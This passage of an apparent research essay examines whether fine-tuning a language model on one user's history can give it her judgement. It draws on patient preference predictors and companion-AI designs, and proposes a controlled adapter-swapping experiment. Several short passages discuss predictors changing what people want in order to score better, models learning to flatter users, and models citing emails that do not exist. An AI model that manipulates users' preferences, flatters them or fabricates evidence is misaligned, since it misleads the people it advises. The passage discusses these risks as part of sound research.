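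Ruth's remark that the rush job would have spoiled the bindings similarly rules out the possibility that she was simply too busy, but it doesn't show how much quality she would give up to spare an old employee's feelings. Someone could ask her, but her answer may not be stable, and sometimes there may be no settled rule to find. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that people's first few choices in moral dilemmas can look inconsistent, and that they may judge similar cases differently.

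Assumptions and reasons together can therefore narrow the possibilities to a few plausible ones, without proving which is right. This would be a serious limit if the model had to be certain, but user-specific judgement requires only that the model do better on Ruth's new cases than it would without her record. The mere possibility of a double does not prevent that.

### Predicting a choice and judging a case

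A model might predict Ruth's choices well and still lack judgement. Someone with good judgement works out which reasons bear on a case and decides on the basis of those reasons. Fine-tuning on her interaction history rewards a model for making Ruth's words and choices more probable, which it could do without responding to her reasons. An accountant, for example, might predict her discounts from the workshop's bank balance without knowing why she gives them.

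The point about spotting reasons goes back to Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation requires. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies this idea to language models. On this account, practical wisdom includes working out which features of a situation matter, as well as acting on a description that already contains them.

Suppose Ruth mentions in passing that her employee has started asking a colleague to read him the job sheets. A shrewd friend would wonder about his eyesight and might suggest an eye test, which is not one of the three options Ruth was considering. Predicting which of the three she will pick doesn't require a model to detect the possible eyesight problem. The flight and kidney experiments had the same limitation, because the researchers had chosen which features mattered and listed them for the model.

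Zare also argues that a lasting character requires more than approved outputs. The system needs a body to regulate, so that something is at stake for it. It also needs continuity over time and a model of itself that connects its history to stable values. Training an adapter on Ruth's letters gives a model neither a body nor a stake in the outcome.

These conditions concern whether a model has a character of its own, but Ruth's adapter only has to respond to new cases in a way that fits Ruth's character. On a functional account of judgement, the right pattern of responses is enough. The advice should change when a relevant fact changes, stay the same when an irrelevant one does, and keep doing so in unfamiliar cases. If Ruth cares about loyalty, the advice should depend on whether the man has worked for her for twenty years or twenty days, but not on whether she types the question in capital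 letters. Zare asks for similar evidence that a model's dispositions survive disturbances, new situations and changed incentives before anyone calls it aligned.

The functional reply makes the dispute testable, but it also sets a high standard. The accountant's method fails as soon as Ruth gives a discount in a bad month, and an adapter that handles customer letters but not staff would fail in the same way. A test would also have to leave some important facts for the model to find. If Ruth herself misses the clue about the job sheets, the model can't learn to notice it from her record, and the best advice for her would depend partly on the model's general ability.

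### Past choices and present values

Another objection is that the record is the wrong thing for a model to learn, even if the model could learn all of it. The record shows what Ruth wrote and chose when dealing with particular people and requests. She may since have changed her mind or regretted what she did, so a perfect copy of her past behaviour could conflict with what she would now endorse on reflection.

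Alpay and Alpay describe the diary of someone who is considering joining the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The diary includes a friendly meal with two missionaries, quoted messages, and a passage in which an AI assistant speculates that one of the missionaries was trying to constrain the diarist. If a developer merges all this into one block of text, a model may mistake the diarist's enjoyment of the meal for agreement to be baptised, and the assistant's speculation for evidence of what the missionary intended.

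Their remedy is to label each entry as an observation, quotation, feeling, interpretation, generated text or declaration, and to record which entries it came from. A claim repeated in five summaries of the same entry then counts as having one source. For example, Ruth's assistant may once have guessed that she was afraid of conflict. If later summaries copied that guess, training on all of them would reinforce it even though Ruth never confirmed it.

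Ruth's record can also contain evidence of what she endorses. She regretted sending the angry letter, and wrote that putting off the landlord had hurt her. A developer could give such second thoughts more weight in training, or ask her to mark the decisions she still stands by. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that a patient's deeper values are the right target, even when they differ from the choice the patient would have made. In their example, a patient refuses treatment out of terror of needles, and doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs because of that fear.

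The needle case is easy because almost anyone would call the fear an obstacle. Ruth's reluctance to confront people is harder to classify because it might be a weakness she would like to overcome or a form of kindness she would defend. She can settle which it is, but her past choices can't, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

Alpay and Alpay would keep such decisions separate from the archive, so that only an explicit instruction from the owner changes the rules a system follows. The owner could replace an old preference at any time. This favours keeping endorsed values in a note that Ruth can read and edit, even if she also has an adapter. Changing a line in a note is much easier than finding and removing a tendency in the weights.

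### The dispute over a model of one patient

S, the patient in a vegetative state who left no instructions, can't edit a note or correct a prediction. For patients like her, Earp and colleagues propose a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. They would fine-tune it on material such as emails, health records and questionnaires, ideally with the patient's permission in advance. People could also provide data by playing games designed to make them trade one value against another. Developers could train for longer on medically relevant material. Earp and colleagues expect the model to infer the structure behind a person's preferences, and so to predict their wishes about treatments that no survey had asked about.

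Critics of the earlier, survey-based predictor argued that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons, and so cannot respect the patient's autonomy. Earp and colleagues call this a double standard. When a relative reports what a patient said last week, doctors don't ask whether the relative fully understands the patient's reasons. Many patients can't explain their own preferences.

This is a good reply when someone is reporting a known wish. It is weaker when S never discussed the treatment, because the relative then has to apply what she cared about to a case she never considered. Doing this well usually requires some grasp of her reasons. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues add that a model could offer reasons for relatives to check, for example by citing an old email in which the patient said never to keep them alive in a certain state. But a fine-tuned model can convincingly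 cite an email that doesn't exist, so someone would still need to check the archive.

Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, doubts that predicting words is a suitable way to predict medical choices. Sharadin's comparison is with models of the atmosphere, which also make predictions, but which no amount of data would enable to predict which treatment someone wants. The comparison is weak because people express their choices in words. If the training text includes a person's decisions, predicting the text includes predicting those decisions, although they would be a small part of it.

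Sharadin's other technical objection is harder to answer. A model's response can depend on the politeness, punctuation or wording of the question, and fine-tuning can change which wordings work. S's wishes do not depend on a doctor's punctuation, so a model whose answers do would fail the functional test of judgement. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test wordings and combine the answers to several of them, and that people are also sensitive to how others put a question. Combining answers would make the prediction steadier, but it could still reflect what most patients want, a possibility raised by two other critics, Starke and Jox. Earp and colleagues answer that training for longer, or changing more of the weights, can make the model rely more on the patient's own data. Only an experiment can show whether it would then extend S's views correctly to a new treatment.

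Sharadin's ethical objection is that a predictor can improve its score by changing what people want. A system that recommends videos may do better if its users develop tastes that are easier to predict, and medical preferences could be changed in the same way. The danger arises when people see the predictions and their reactions become new training data. A model trained once on a fixed archive cannot change the choices it is trained to predict, because they have already been made. Ruth's assistant, which talks to her every week, is more exposed to this danger than a model that someone consults only after S loses consciousness.

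Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the model is unnecessary if the patient's digital records contain evidence that bears directly on the decision, and unhelpful if they don't. In the first case, relatives and doctors should look at the evidence itself, along with when the patient said it, to whom, and whether it was a joke. In the second, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, so the result looks personal when it isn't.

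Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. For most of her life she belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a close friend that she had doubts, but she hid them from her family. Marchegiani expects a model trained on her messages to repeat the older view because it appears more often. Giving personal messages extra weight would not help, since Alice expressed both views in private.

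A developer could reduce the problem by including the date and recipient of each message in the training text. The model might then learn that Alice speaks differently to her friend than to her mother. Someone would still have to decide which conversation better represents her, and seeing the original messages would help.

The dilemma leaves out the kind of evidence that matters most for judgement. Marchegiani counts evidence as relevant if it bears directly on the decision, such as a statement about treatment, risk or religion. Ruth's early payment to her supplier doesn't bear directly on what to do about her employee, but it isn't general information about workshop owners either. Hundreds of choices like this could together reveal how she weighs one thing against another, even if each reveals little on its own. A model that could draw on them would be neither unnecessary nor dependent on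 population averages. No experiment has shown convincingly that per-user training can do this, so Marchegiani may be right about existing models, even though the dilemma doesn't rule out better ones.

As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search a patient's records and show the original statements, sorted into those for and against a treatment. Relatives could check every item, though they might also read messages the patient never meant them to see. The sorting also involves more judgement than it seems to, because it can rely on inferences about what the patient would have wanted, and these could be wrong. In Marchegiani's sample output, for example, Alice's registration as an organ donor counts against life support, and a remark that her faith matters to her counts in favour.

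The experimental results do not settle the dispute. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Starke and Jox helped develop the system. Its three versions were up to 70.6% accurate, and all of them did better than the participants' partners. One version used only demographic data, so a model can outperform a partner without using anything about the patient beyond demographics. The researchers fitted the models to many people's answers and did not fine-tune a language model on one person's data.

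Language models have reached similar accuracy with examples in their input. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng) reports that GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of people's choices between treatments in one experiment. In another, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Park and colleagues, a different team from ProTTT's, used interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues cite this result in support of the P4, but Marchegiani points out that the interviews were in the prompt, not the weights. Ahn and colleagues found with other surveys that such scores can also be high when a model mostly predicts the average answer.

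The P4 team's project has since moved towards asking people directly. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an assistant that presents scenarios, learns how someone's priorities change between them, and applies these priorities to new medical decisions. It shows which values led to each suggestion and points out inconsistencies. In an early prototype, participants and the system agreed 86.7% of the time. NUS Medicine does not report how often predicting the most popular choice would have matched participants' choices, or whether participants chose before they saw the system's suggestion. If they chose afterwards, some of the agreement could be due to persuasion, which is Sharadin's worry.

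Even so, asking people while they can still answer deals with several of the objections better than a larger archive would. Their responses to the scenarios can distinguish between explanations that past behaviour leaves open, and people can reject values that the system has inferred wrongly. The responses would also fit easily in a prompt.

### Being fitted to someone and being partial to them

A separate objection concerns Ruth's relationship with her assistant. A good friend gives her extra time and tells her unwelcome truths because their shared history is a reason to treat her differently from a stranger. Fitting a model to Ruth gives it information about her, but information alone is not such a reason, since a con artist might know her just as well. An operator could also copy her adapter to another server, and the copy would fit her as well as the original without ever having interacted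 with her. So if relationship-specific judgement depends on having a friend's reasons, training on the history cannot supply it.

Cochinescu (2026), in *Love for Believable AI*, shows how much of a friend's behaviour a system can reproduce without such reasons. The design has two parts. The system keeps an estimate of each user's current state and needs, built from their shared history, and it gives some users more of its limited resources than others. Every user gets a guaranteed minimum. Users then compete for a surplus of longer replies, additional memories and unprompted contact, in proportion to

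weight = trust × (1 − e^(−turns/12))

where turns is the number of messages the user has sent. A user with 40 turns and a trust score of 0.8 has a weight of about 0.77, while a newcomer with 4 turns and a score of 0.1 has about 0.03. If a third user has a weight of 0.25, the first gets almost three quarters of the surplus.

Cochinescu tested this on invented relationships, with no human participants. The system estimated a user's hidden state more accurately with that user's history than with another user's, by 0.375 on average, though not in every run. Everything specific to the user was in stored data, and the language model's weights never changed.

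The trust score shows how far this is from a relationship. It rises with the length of the user's messages and with references to shared experiences, and in these experiments it could not fall. If Ruth wrote a long, furious message after the assistant let her down, her score would go up. Cochinescu does not present the score as real trust or claim that the system feels attachment.

The objection may well be right about friendship, but relationship-specific judgement requires less. To know when to contradict Ruth, an assistant has to respond correctly to what happened after earlier objections and to whether she has already made a promise, but it doesn't have to owe her anything. The copied adapter would do this as well as the original until the two had different conversations with her.

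Partiality could even make the advice worse. The guaranteed minimum in Cochinescu's design protects other users, but Ruth's employee isn't a user. An assistant that took her side like a loyal friend might give too little weight to what is fair to him. Cochinescu argues that partiality differs from sycophancy because giving someone more time and attention need not change what the system tells them. Partiality would be useful to Ruth if the assistant thought more carefully about her problem and was no less honest about her part in it.

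### A model that shares its user's values

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes training a model to emulate one person's personality, values and preferences, instead of giving it the character of a helpful assistant. The proposal is based on the expectation that people will soon direct many powerful AI agents at once and will need to trust them to pursue the right goals without constant instructions. An agent that shared its user's goals would largely avoid the usual conflict between someone who gives orders and someone who carries them out. The user would still decide what was worth doing but could leave the agents to work out how to do it.

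The proposal is also meant to improve security. An ordinary assistant serves many people and can mistake an attacker's message for a legitimate request. A model built to be one particular person would not need to accept instructions from anyone else, and could screen the messages she receives for manipulation.

Gwern argues that prompting a model with fixed weights will not give it judgement specific to a user, because of limits in how developers train assistants and in how much a model can do with text in its context window. The essay proposes combining continual training on the user's text with questions chosen to reveal as much as possible about her. The model would also reason at length in writing and generate more training examples from the data it already has. This is more promising than training on an archive alone, because the questions could distinguish between explanations that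 Ruth's past choices leave open, and continual training would help the model keep up as she changes. The written reasoning also resembles the method that improved fine-tuning in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

Gwern's argument that a guardian angel is trustworthy by definition, because it shares its user's values, holds only if training has copied the right values. If Ruth avoided difficult conversations because she lost her nerve, and the model learned this as a love of peace, a whole team of agents would avoid every such conversation on her behalf. Gwern also wants the model to produce work like the user's but of higher quality. This requires separating the habits that express her values from those that are mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be done from her behaviour alone. Gwern rates the essay's conclusions only as "possible" and does not claim that guardian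 angels would solve the wider problem of aligning AI.

A perfect emulation could also be a poor adviser. Ruth asked her assistant to object more strongly to what she writes late at night because she doesn't trust her judgement then. A model that reproduced her reluctance to confront people would be no more likely than she is to bring up the employee's mistakes this week.

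## An experiment that could separate trained-in judgement from other effects

Training might improve a model's advice on Ruth's new cases even if no model can be certain what she would decide. No experiment so far can show this, because each lacks at least one control. For example, Geyko and colleagues swapped private adapters between users without matching the users' films, while Romanova and colleagues matched the content but had no private adapters. One experiment could combine these controls. It would need at least a hundred people with long interaction histories who are willing to answer a common set of questions.

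### Four adapters and four inputs

The experiment crosses four adapters with four inputs. Each test question therefore goes to sixteen versions of the same base model.

| Adapter | What the researchers train it on | What a win for the user's own adapter over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Chance alone |
| Pooled | Many other people's decisions | Practice at the task, and knowledge of what most people choose |
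| Content-matched other user's | One other person's record on similar subjects | Practice at those subjects, and the effect of training on one narrow record |
| Own | The user's record | |

Both single-person adapters should start from the pooled one, so that they differ only in whose record they were trained on last. Liu and colleagues match replacement records only on what was known before the user acted, and this experiment should do the same. If the researchers also matched on Ruth's decisions, they might choose someone who shares her judgement, and the control would then hide the effect they were looking for.

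The four inputs are no user information, the best available profile, retrieved records and the full history. Testing them shows whether a summary, a few well-chosen records or the whole history would work as well as training. A weak profile would make the adapter look better by comparison, so the researchers should try several profiles on questions outside the final test and keep the best. Every version of the model should have the same time to reason before it answers.

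The prompted versions need training too. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) includes a suitable baseline, a single adapter trained on many users' examples, each preceded by that user's earlier examples. This teaches the model to use a history without storing any one user's. The pooled training should mix examples with and without histories. When Romanova and colleagues gave histories to a model they had trained without any, one version stopped producing valid answers altogether.

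Wigbels and colleagues ran a smaller version of this crossed design, testing the model with and without the participant's adapter and with and without retrieval. The adapter's effect on how often the model's top answer matched the participant's was almost the same whether or not the model used retrieval. But neither the adapter nor retrieval had brought the model closer to individual participants' answers, so neither had much to add to the other.

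### Choosing the test cases

The test cases should date from after the training record ends, so that the record doesn't contain the answers. They should also be cases on which people disagree. The researchers could put candidate questions to a separate group and keep those where, say, no option gets more than 60% of the answers. A model that knows only what most people think would then score poorly.

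The cases should come from a domain that is absent from the person's history, as staff matters are from Ruth's. The simplest way is to choose one domain for the whole panel and delete every conversation about it from everyone's record. Kirk and colleagues did something similar by adding conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic their training data had not covered as a separate category. Their fine-tuned models kept their advantage on that topic, though the advantage was only in how much people liked the conversation.

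Participants choose between fixed options before they see any model's answer, so that a model's phrasing or arguments cannot influence their choices. About a month later, they answer the same questions again. The share of answers they repeat gives a rough upper limit on how often a model could match their choices.

### The same questions with someone else's answers

Even a well-matched history differs from Ruth's in many ways. Another bookbinder has different suppliers, writes longer letters and may never have had a dispute with a landlord. An adapter trained on that bookbinder's history could do worse on Ruth's questions for any of these reasons. The strictest control removes these differences by training a second adapter on the same questions as Ruth's adapter, but with someone else's answers.

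Suppose Ruth and Tom, who owns another workshop, both answer 300 dilemmas about customers, suppliers and neighbours. In one, a reliable supplier is short of cash and asks for payment a month early. Ruth would pay and Tom would wait. Wherever they disagree, their training examples differ only in the chosen option. The researchers train an adapter on each person's answers, using the same starting weights, example order and number of training steps. If Ruth's adapter then predicts her choices about staff better than Tom's adapter does, the advantage must come from her decisions or from random variation between training runs.

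This control requires a panel in which everyone answers the same items, because no two people's ordinary histories contain the same situations in the same words. The panel also saves work, since Tom's and Ruth's adapters serve as controls for each other.

Their answers could still differ in ways that have little to do with judgement. If Ruth tends to pick the first option, or prefers action to waiting, her adapter may learn only that tendency. The researchers can shuffle the options and write the dilemmas so that the generous choice is sometimes to act and sometimes to wait. They can also compare Ruth with people who have similar overall tendencies.

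People may also answer invented dilemmas more nobly than they behave, so each participant needs two adapters, one trained on their panel answers and one on their real history. The first tests whether training on a person's decisions can put their judgement into the weights under favourable conditions. The second tests whether ordinary use of an assistant provides enough evidence to do so.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this control. In one of its data sets, four people labelled the same pairs of sentences by whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. The researchers trained a separate adapter on each person's labels and explanations. The table shows how often two small models gave the same label as the person.

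| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples from the person | 47.2% | 31.5% |
| A profile and 50 examples in the input | 54.5% | 41.2% |
| An adapter trained on the person | 63.8% | 51.2% |

Training produced a large gain, but the adapters learned from hundreds of examples and the prompts contained only 50. Much larger prompted models also narrowed the gap. Part of the gain may not be personal, because anyone's labels would have taught the model the conventions of the task. Scoring each adapter against the other three people's labels would show how much of the gain is personal.

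Applying the method to judgement would require new data. Chen and colleagues used data in which the same people answered shared questions and explained each decision, and they note that public data of this kind are scarce. In Twin-2K-500, many people answered the same questions, some of them twice, but the dataset doesn't include their conversations with an assistant.

### How many points belong to the user

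Suppose the experiment produced these results, averaged over all users. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Agreement with users' choices |
|---|---|
| Pooled adapter, nothing in the input | 62% |
| Matched other user's adapter, nothing in the input | 65% |
| Own adapter, nothing in the input | 68% |
| Pooled adapter, with retrieval | 67% |
| Own adapter, with retrieval | 69% |
| Users' own answers a month earlier | 80% |

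The user's own adapter beats the pooled one by 6 points, and another person's adapter beats it by 3, so only 3 of the 6 points are specific to the user. If 80% is the ceiling, the largest possible gain over the pooled adapter is 18 points, and the user-specific gain is a sixth of that.

Ruth's own adapter, with no history in the input, scores one point more than retrieval. A developer who already has retrieval would care more about the two points gained by adding the adapter to it. Part of that gain could again come from practice. The researchers would test this by combining the matched other user's adapter with Ruth's retrieved records. If that combination scored 68%, only one of the two points would depend on training on Ruth's history.

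The 80% is a rough ceiling and probably too low. Suppose that on questions with two options, people pick the one they generally favour 89% of the time. If they answer the same question twice, their answers will agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80), but a model that always named the favoured option would be right 89% of the time. On that assumption, user-specific training achieved only a ninth of the possible 27-point gain.

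### Swapping adapters between two users

Some adapters work better than others for everybody, and some people are easier to predict. A full swap, which tests every adapter on every person, separates these two effects from the effect of matching an adapter to its owner. These scores are also invented.

| | Ruth's choices | Tom's choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's adapter | 70% | 62% | 66% |
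| Tom's adapter | 64% | 68% | 66% |
| Average | 67% | 65% | 66% |

Ruth's adapter does 8 points better on Ruth than on Tom, which overstates how personal it is, because Ruth's choices are easier to predict on average (67% against 65%). Tom's does only 4 points better on Tom than on Ruth, which understates it for the same reason. We can remove the averages by treating each score as a sum:

score = overall average + adapter effect + user effect + pairing effect

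Ruth's adapter has the same average score as Tom's, so its effect is zero. Ruth's choices are easier to predict, which adds one point to the overall average of 66. If matching the adapter to the user made no difference, her adapter would score 66 + 0 + 1 = 67 on her choices. It scores 70, so the pairing effect is 3. The same calculation gives 3 for Tom with his own adapter and −3 for each mismatched pair.

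Psychologists use this method to study how people see one another. In the social relations model, which David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s, one person's view of another has three parts. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) gives the example of Alan, who thinks Debby is very intelligent. He may think most people are intelligent, most people may think Debby is intelligent, or he may have a particularly high opinion of her. The last is a relationship effect, which corresponds to the pairing effect here. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* describes it as the statistical interaction between the two people.

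With only one score per pair, the researchers cannot distinguish a pairing effect from chance. Back and Kenny say that this takes at least two observations of each pair. The researchers could train each adapter more than once and use two separate sets of questions.

In a real experiment, researchers would swap adapters within small groups. Psychologists usually ask four to six people to rate one another, and a group of five would give 25 combinations of adapter and user. The pairing effect depends on the size of the group. In the example, each adapter predicts its owner 6 points better than the other adapter does. That advantage gives a pairing effect of 3 with two people but would give 4.8 with five, because matched scores would make up a smaller share of each average. Reporting the 6-point difference as well is therefore clearer.

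### Three checks on what the adapter has learned

The researchers remove all text about the user from the input, including the history, any profile and any saved notes. If the user's own adapter still beats one trained on the same questions with someone else's answers, the difference comes from the weights. They should also leave this text out of the input during training. Otherwise the adapter may learn to depend on notes that are missing in the test, and a poor score would be weak evidence about what weights can hold.

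*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar test on models that score replies according to a user's preferences. One method adapted part of the model to the user's past choices, then scored new replies without those choices in the input. Adding the choices back to the input made little difference to the model's accuracy, apparently because the adapted weights already held whatever the model could use from them.

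*Aplaud* (2026) shows how this check can mislead. It trained a small set of weights, an adapter, for each person on survey answers, and every method it compared did worse without a profile in the input. But the profile contained demographic facts and ten answers that were not in the training data, so the adapter could not have learned them. A fair deletion check has to train the adapter on the same record that the profile comes from.

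The researchers turn what the adapter has learned into a written profile, then give it to the base model without the adapter. For a fair comparison, this base model should have the pooled training but no personal training. If it does as well as the model with the adapter, a written profile can hold everything useful in the adapter, and Ruth could read and correct that profile.

Asking the adapted model to describe Ruth may not work, because a model can act on a tendency that it fails to report. Another model could instead read the adapted model's answers to several hundred new dilemmas and describe the pattern. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) uses a more direct method, training an extra adapter on many fine-tuned versions of a model, each paired with questions and correct answers about how it differs from the original. The extra adapter is then added to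 a new fine-tuned version and is meant to make that model describe its own changes.

The written profile needs a length limit, since a long enough one could list the adapter's answer to every likely question. If the base model does worse with the profile than with the adapter, the adapter may hold something hard to put into words, or the profile may be a poor description. The second explanation becomes less likely if profiles written in several different ways all do worse than the adapter.

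**New information.** The researchers change one fact in a case and see whether the model's answer changes when the user's does. Ruth might tell an employee of twenty years plainly about his mistakes, but move him to simpler jobs without comment if his wife had just died. Tom's answer might stay the same. Other changes, such as the name of the customer who placed the order, should make no difference. Participants answer both versions, some weeks apart, so that their own choices determine which changes matter.

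An adapter that has learned only to choose the gentlest option will give the same answer throughout. It may do well on an ordinary test if Ruth is usually gentle, but it will fail on the pairs where her choice changes. Some cases should also mention the important fact only in passing, as with the employee who asks a colleague to read him the job sheets.

Two existing benchmarks test related abilities in models that read the history in their input. *HorizonBench* (2026) gives a model six months of conversation, including a life event that changes one of the user's preferences, and requires it to choose the most suitable of five replies. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) labels each of a user's preferences as one to apply or suppress in a particular situation. For example, Ruth's liking for short, brisk sentences suits a price quotation but not a letter of condolence. Researchers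 could adapt the questions from both benchmarks to test for judgement in the weights, which neither benchmark requires.

### Testing relationship-specific judgement

To test whether an assistant contradicts Ruth when it should, the researchers need her ratings of its advice and some evidence of how things turned out. Checking whether its answers match hers is the wrong test, because a useful objection often recommends something she would not have chosen. The researchers also need to vary her past interactions with the assistant while keeping everything else about her the same.

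An experiment could give each participant two assistants, under different names, for several months. Software would assign each new conversation to one of them at random. If Ruth took part and her assistants were called Ada and Ben, both would learn roughly the same kinds of facts about her, but from different conversations. She might have the argument over the angry letter only with Ada. The researchers would then train one adapter on her conversations with Ada and another on those with Ben.

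In the test, Ruth talks to an assistant that she knows as Ada or as Ben. It is randomly assigned either the adapter trained on the past that goes with its name or the one trained on the other past, and she does not know which. All versions have the same factual notes about both pasts in the input, so Ruth can't identify the adapter from a forgotten event. The table shows how to interpret the possible results.

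| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Both of Ruth's adapters do better than another user's, and it does not matter which name goes with which | The adapters have learned about Ruth, but not about a particular relationship |
| Each adapter does best under the name that goes with its past | Some of the judgement depends on what passed between Ruth and that assistant |
| Neither does better than another user's adapter | Training on these conversations taught the model nothing useful about when to contradict her |

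The cases should include both sound and flawed plans, so that an assistant that objects to everything would do badly. They should also include both plans Ruth has announced and plans she has kept to herself. Low-stakes decisions are best, because some participants will by design receive advice from the less suitable adapter.

Ruth should do the rating herself, because raters who don't know her may undervalue advice that suits her. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared replies written with and without a profile of the user. An evaluator who knew nothing about the user preferred the reply written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. This fell to 54.8% when the evaluator could read the user's real profile. Giving the evaluator a scrambled profile instead removed more than half of that drop, so most of it depended on having information about the right person.

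But Ruth may initially rate a reply highly because it is flattering or long. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, each additional 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant chose it. The researchers should keep replies to a similar length and ask Ruth to rate the advice again a month later, when she knows what happened. They could also record whether she reversed or regretted the decision and whether she was glad the assistant had objected. A version that gets high ratings on the day but low ones a month later has probably learned to please her.

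*Tailored to you* shows why such a study needs a control group. People used a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one personalised through a survey, or one with neither. Their ratings of the chatbot's competence rose over the sessions by about the same amount in all three groups. Without the control group, the increase would have looked like a benefit of memory. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much they regretted their decisions or sharing information, so a study of later outcomes may need to be large to detect a difference.

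### How many people, and what they would agree to

The experiment would need about 110 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 3 points between two adapters at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 2 points would require about 250 people, and 1 point about 1,000. These estimates assume that each person answers 40 test questions, that one adapter is right and the other wrong on a quarter of them, and that the true benefit of a person's own adapter varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points. The last two figures are guesses.

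Earlier results suggest that the smaller differences matter. Romanova and colleagues found an advantage of less than a point over their strictest control, but repeating one training run with the same settings changed another model's accuracy by one point. In a study with 530 participants, Kirk and colleagues found that individual tuning improved ratings by 1.46 points out of 100 compared with pooled tuning, but the difference did not appear reliably when people ranked the models after a conversation.

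Testing Ruth's adapter on its own would be much harder. On the same assumption about how often two adapters differ, she would have to answer about 2,200 questions for the test to detect a 3-point advantage, or about 190 for a 10-point one. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to identify who had written an explanation. A classifier was right 57% of the time from a single example and 96% from groups of 50. The experiment could therefore show that a method works for people on average without showing that it has worked for Ruth.

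Participants would have to consent to more than they would in an ordinary survey. Their histories contain information about other people, such as an employee's mistakes or a landlord's letters, and those people have not agreed to its use. Wigbels and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee, removed web addresses and replaced exact dates with relative ones, but still could not rule out that someone might identify a participant. They plan to share the data only under an agreement that forbids trying to identify participants.

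When adapters are swapped, Ruth's adapter might reveal something about her while answering Tom's questions. The researchers can avoid this by recording only which option the model chooses and never showing Tom its text. In the test with two assistants, participants read whole replies, so any adapter from another user should be trained only on panel answers, which contain no private correspondence. Anyone who withdraws should be able to have their adapter deleted as well as their data.

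People may accept panel questions more readily than the use of their private histories. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study gave methods that rely on explicit judgements an acceptability rating of 74 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences from other information a rating of 53. If an adapter trained on panel answers worked as well as one trained on years of conversations, there would be little reason to collect the conversations.

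### What the possible results would mean

The table leaves out the relationship test. "Control" means an adapter trained on the same questions with someone else's answers.

| Result on new cases | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The pooled adapter helps, but the own adapter adds nothing | Training taught the task or what people generally choose |
| The own adapter beats the pooled one but not the matched other user's | More practice on similar subjects helped, whoever the examples came from |
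| The own adapter beats the control on familiar subjects but not in the new domain | It learned narrow habits |
| The panel adapter beats the control in the new domain, but the history adapter does not beat a matched other user's | Training can instil the judgement, but ordinary histories contain too little evidence of it |
| The own adapter beats the control in the new domain, but adds nothing to the full history | Some judgement is in the weights, but the model can get it just as well by reading |
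| The own adapter improves on every input, and a written profile gives the same improvement | Training found something that reading missed, and notes can now carry it |
| The own adapter improves on every input, no written profile matches it, and it responds correctly to new information | Training has given the model judgement that the other methods did not supply |

The last result would be the strongest evidence for training, although a better model might later find the same thing by reading the user's history. The researchers should repeat the comparison with the strongest base model they can fine-tune, because small models read long histories poorly, which makes training look more necessary than it may be.

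A failure would be harder to interpret. If neither training nor reading beat the controls, the record might contain too little about the new domain, or the methods might be too weak to use it. The researchers could ask people who know the participants well, such as Ruth's sister, to predict the same choices. If her sister did much better than the model given the full history, she might be using things that Ruth never wrote down. To check, they could ask a careful stranger to predict Ruth's choices from the record alone. If the stranger also did better than the model, the record contained evidence that the model had failed to use.
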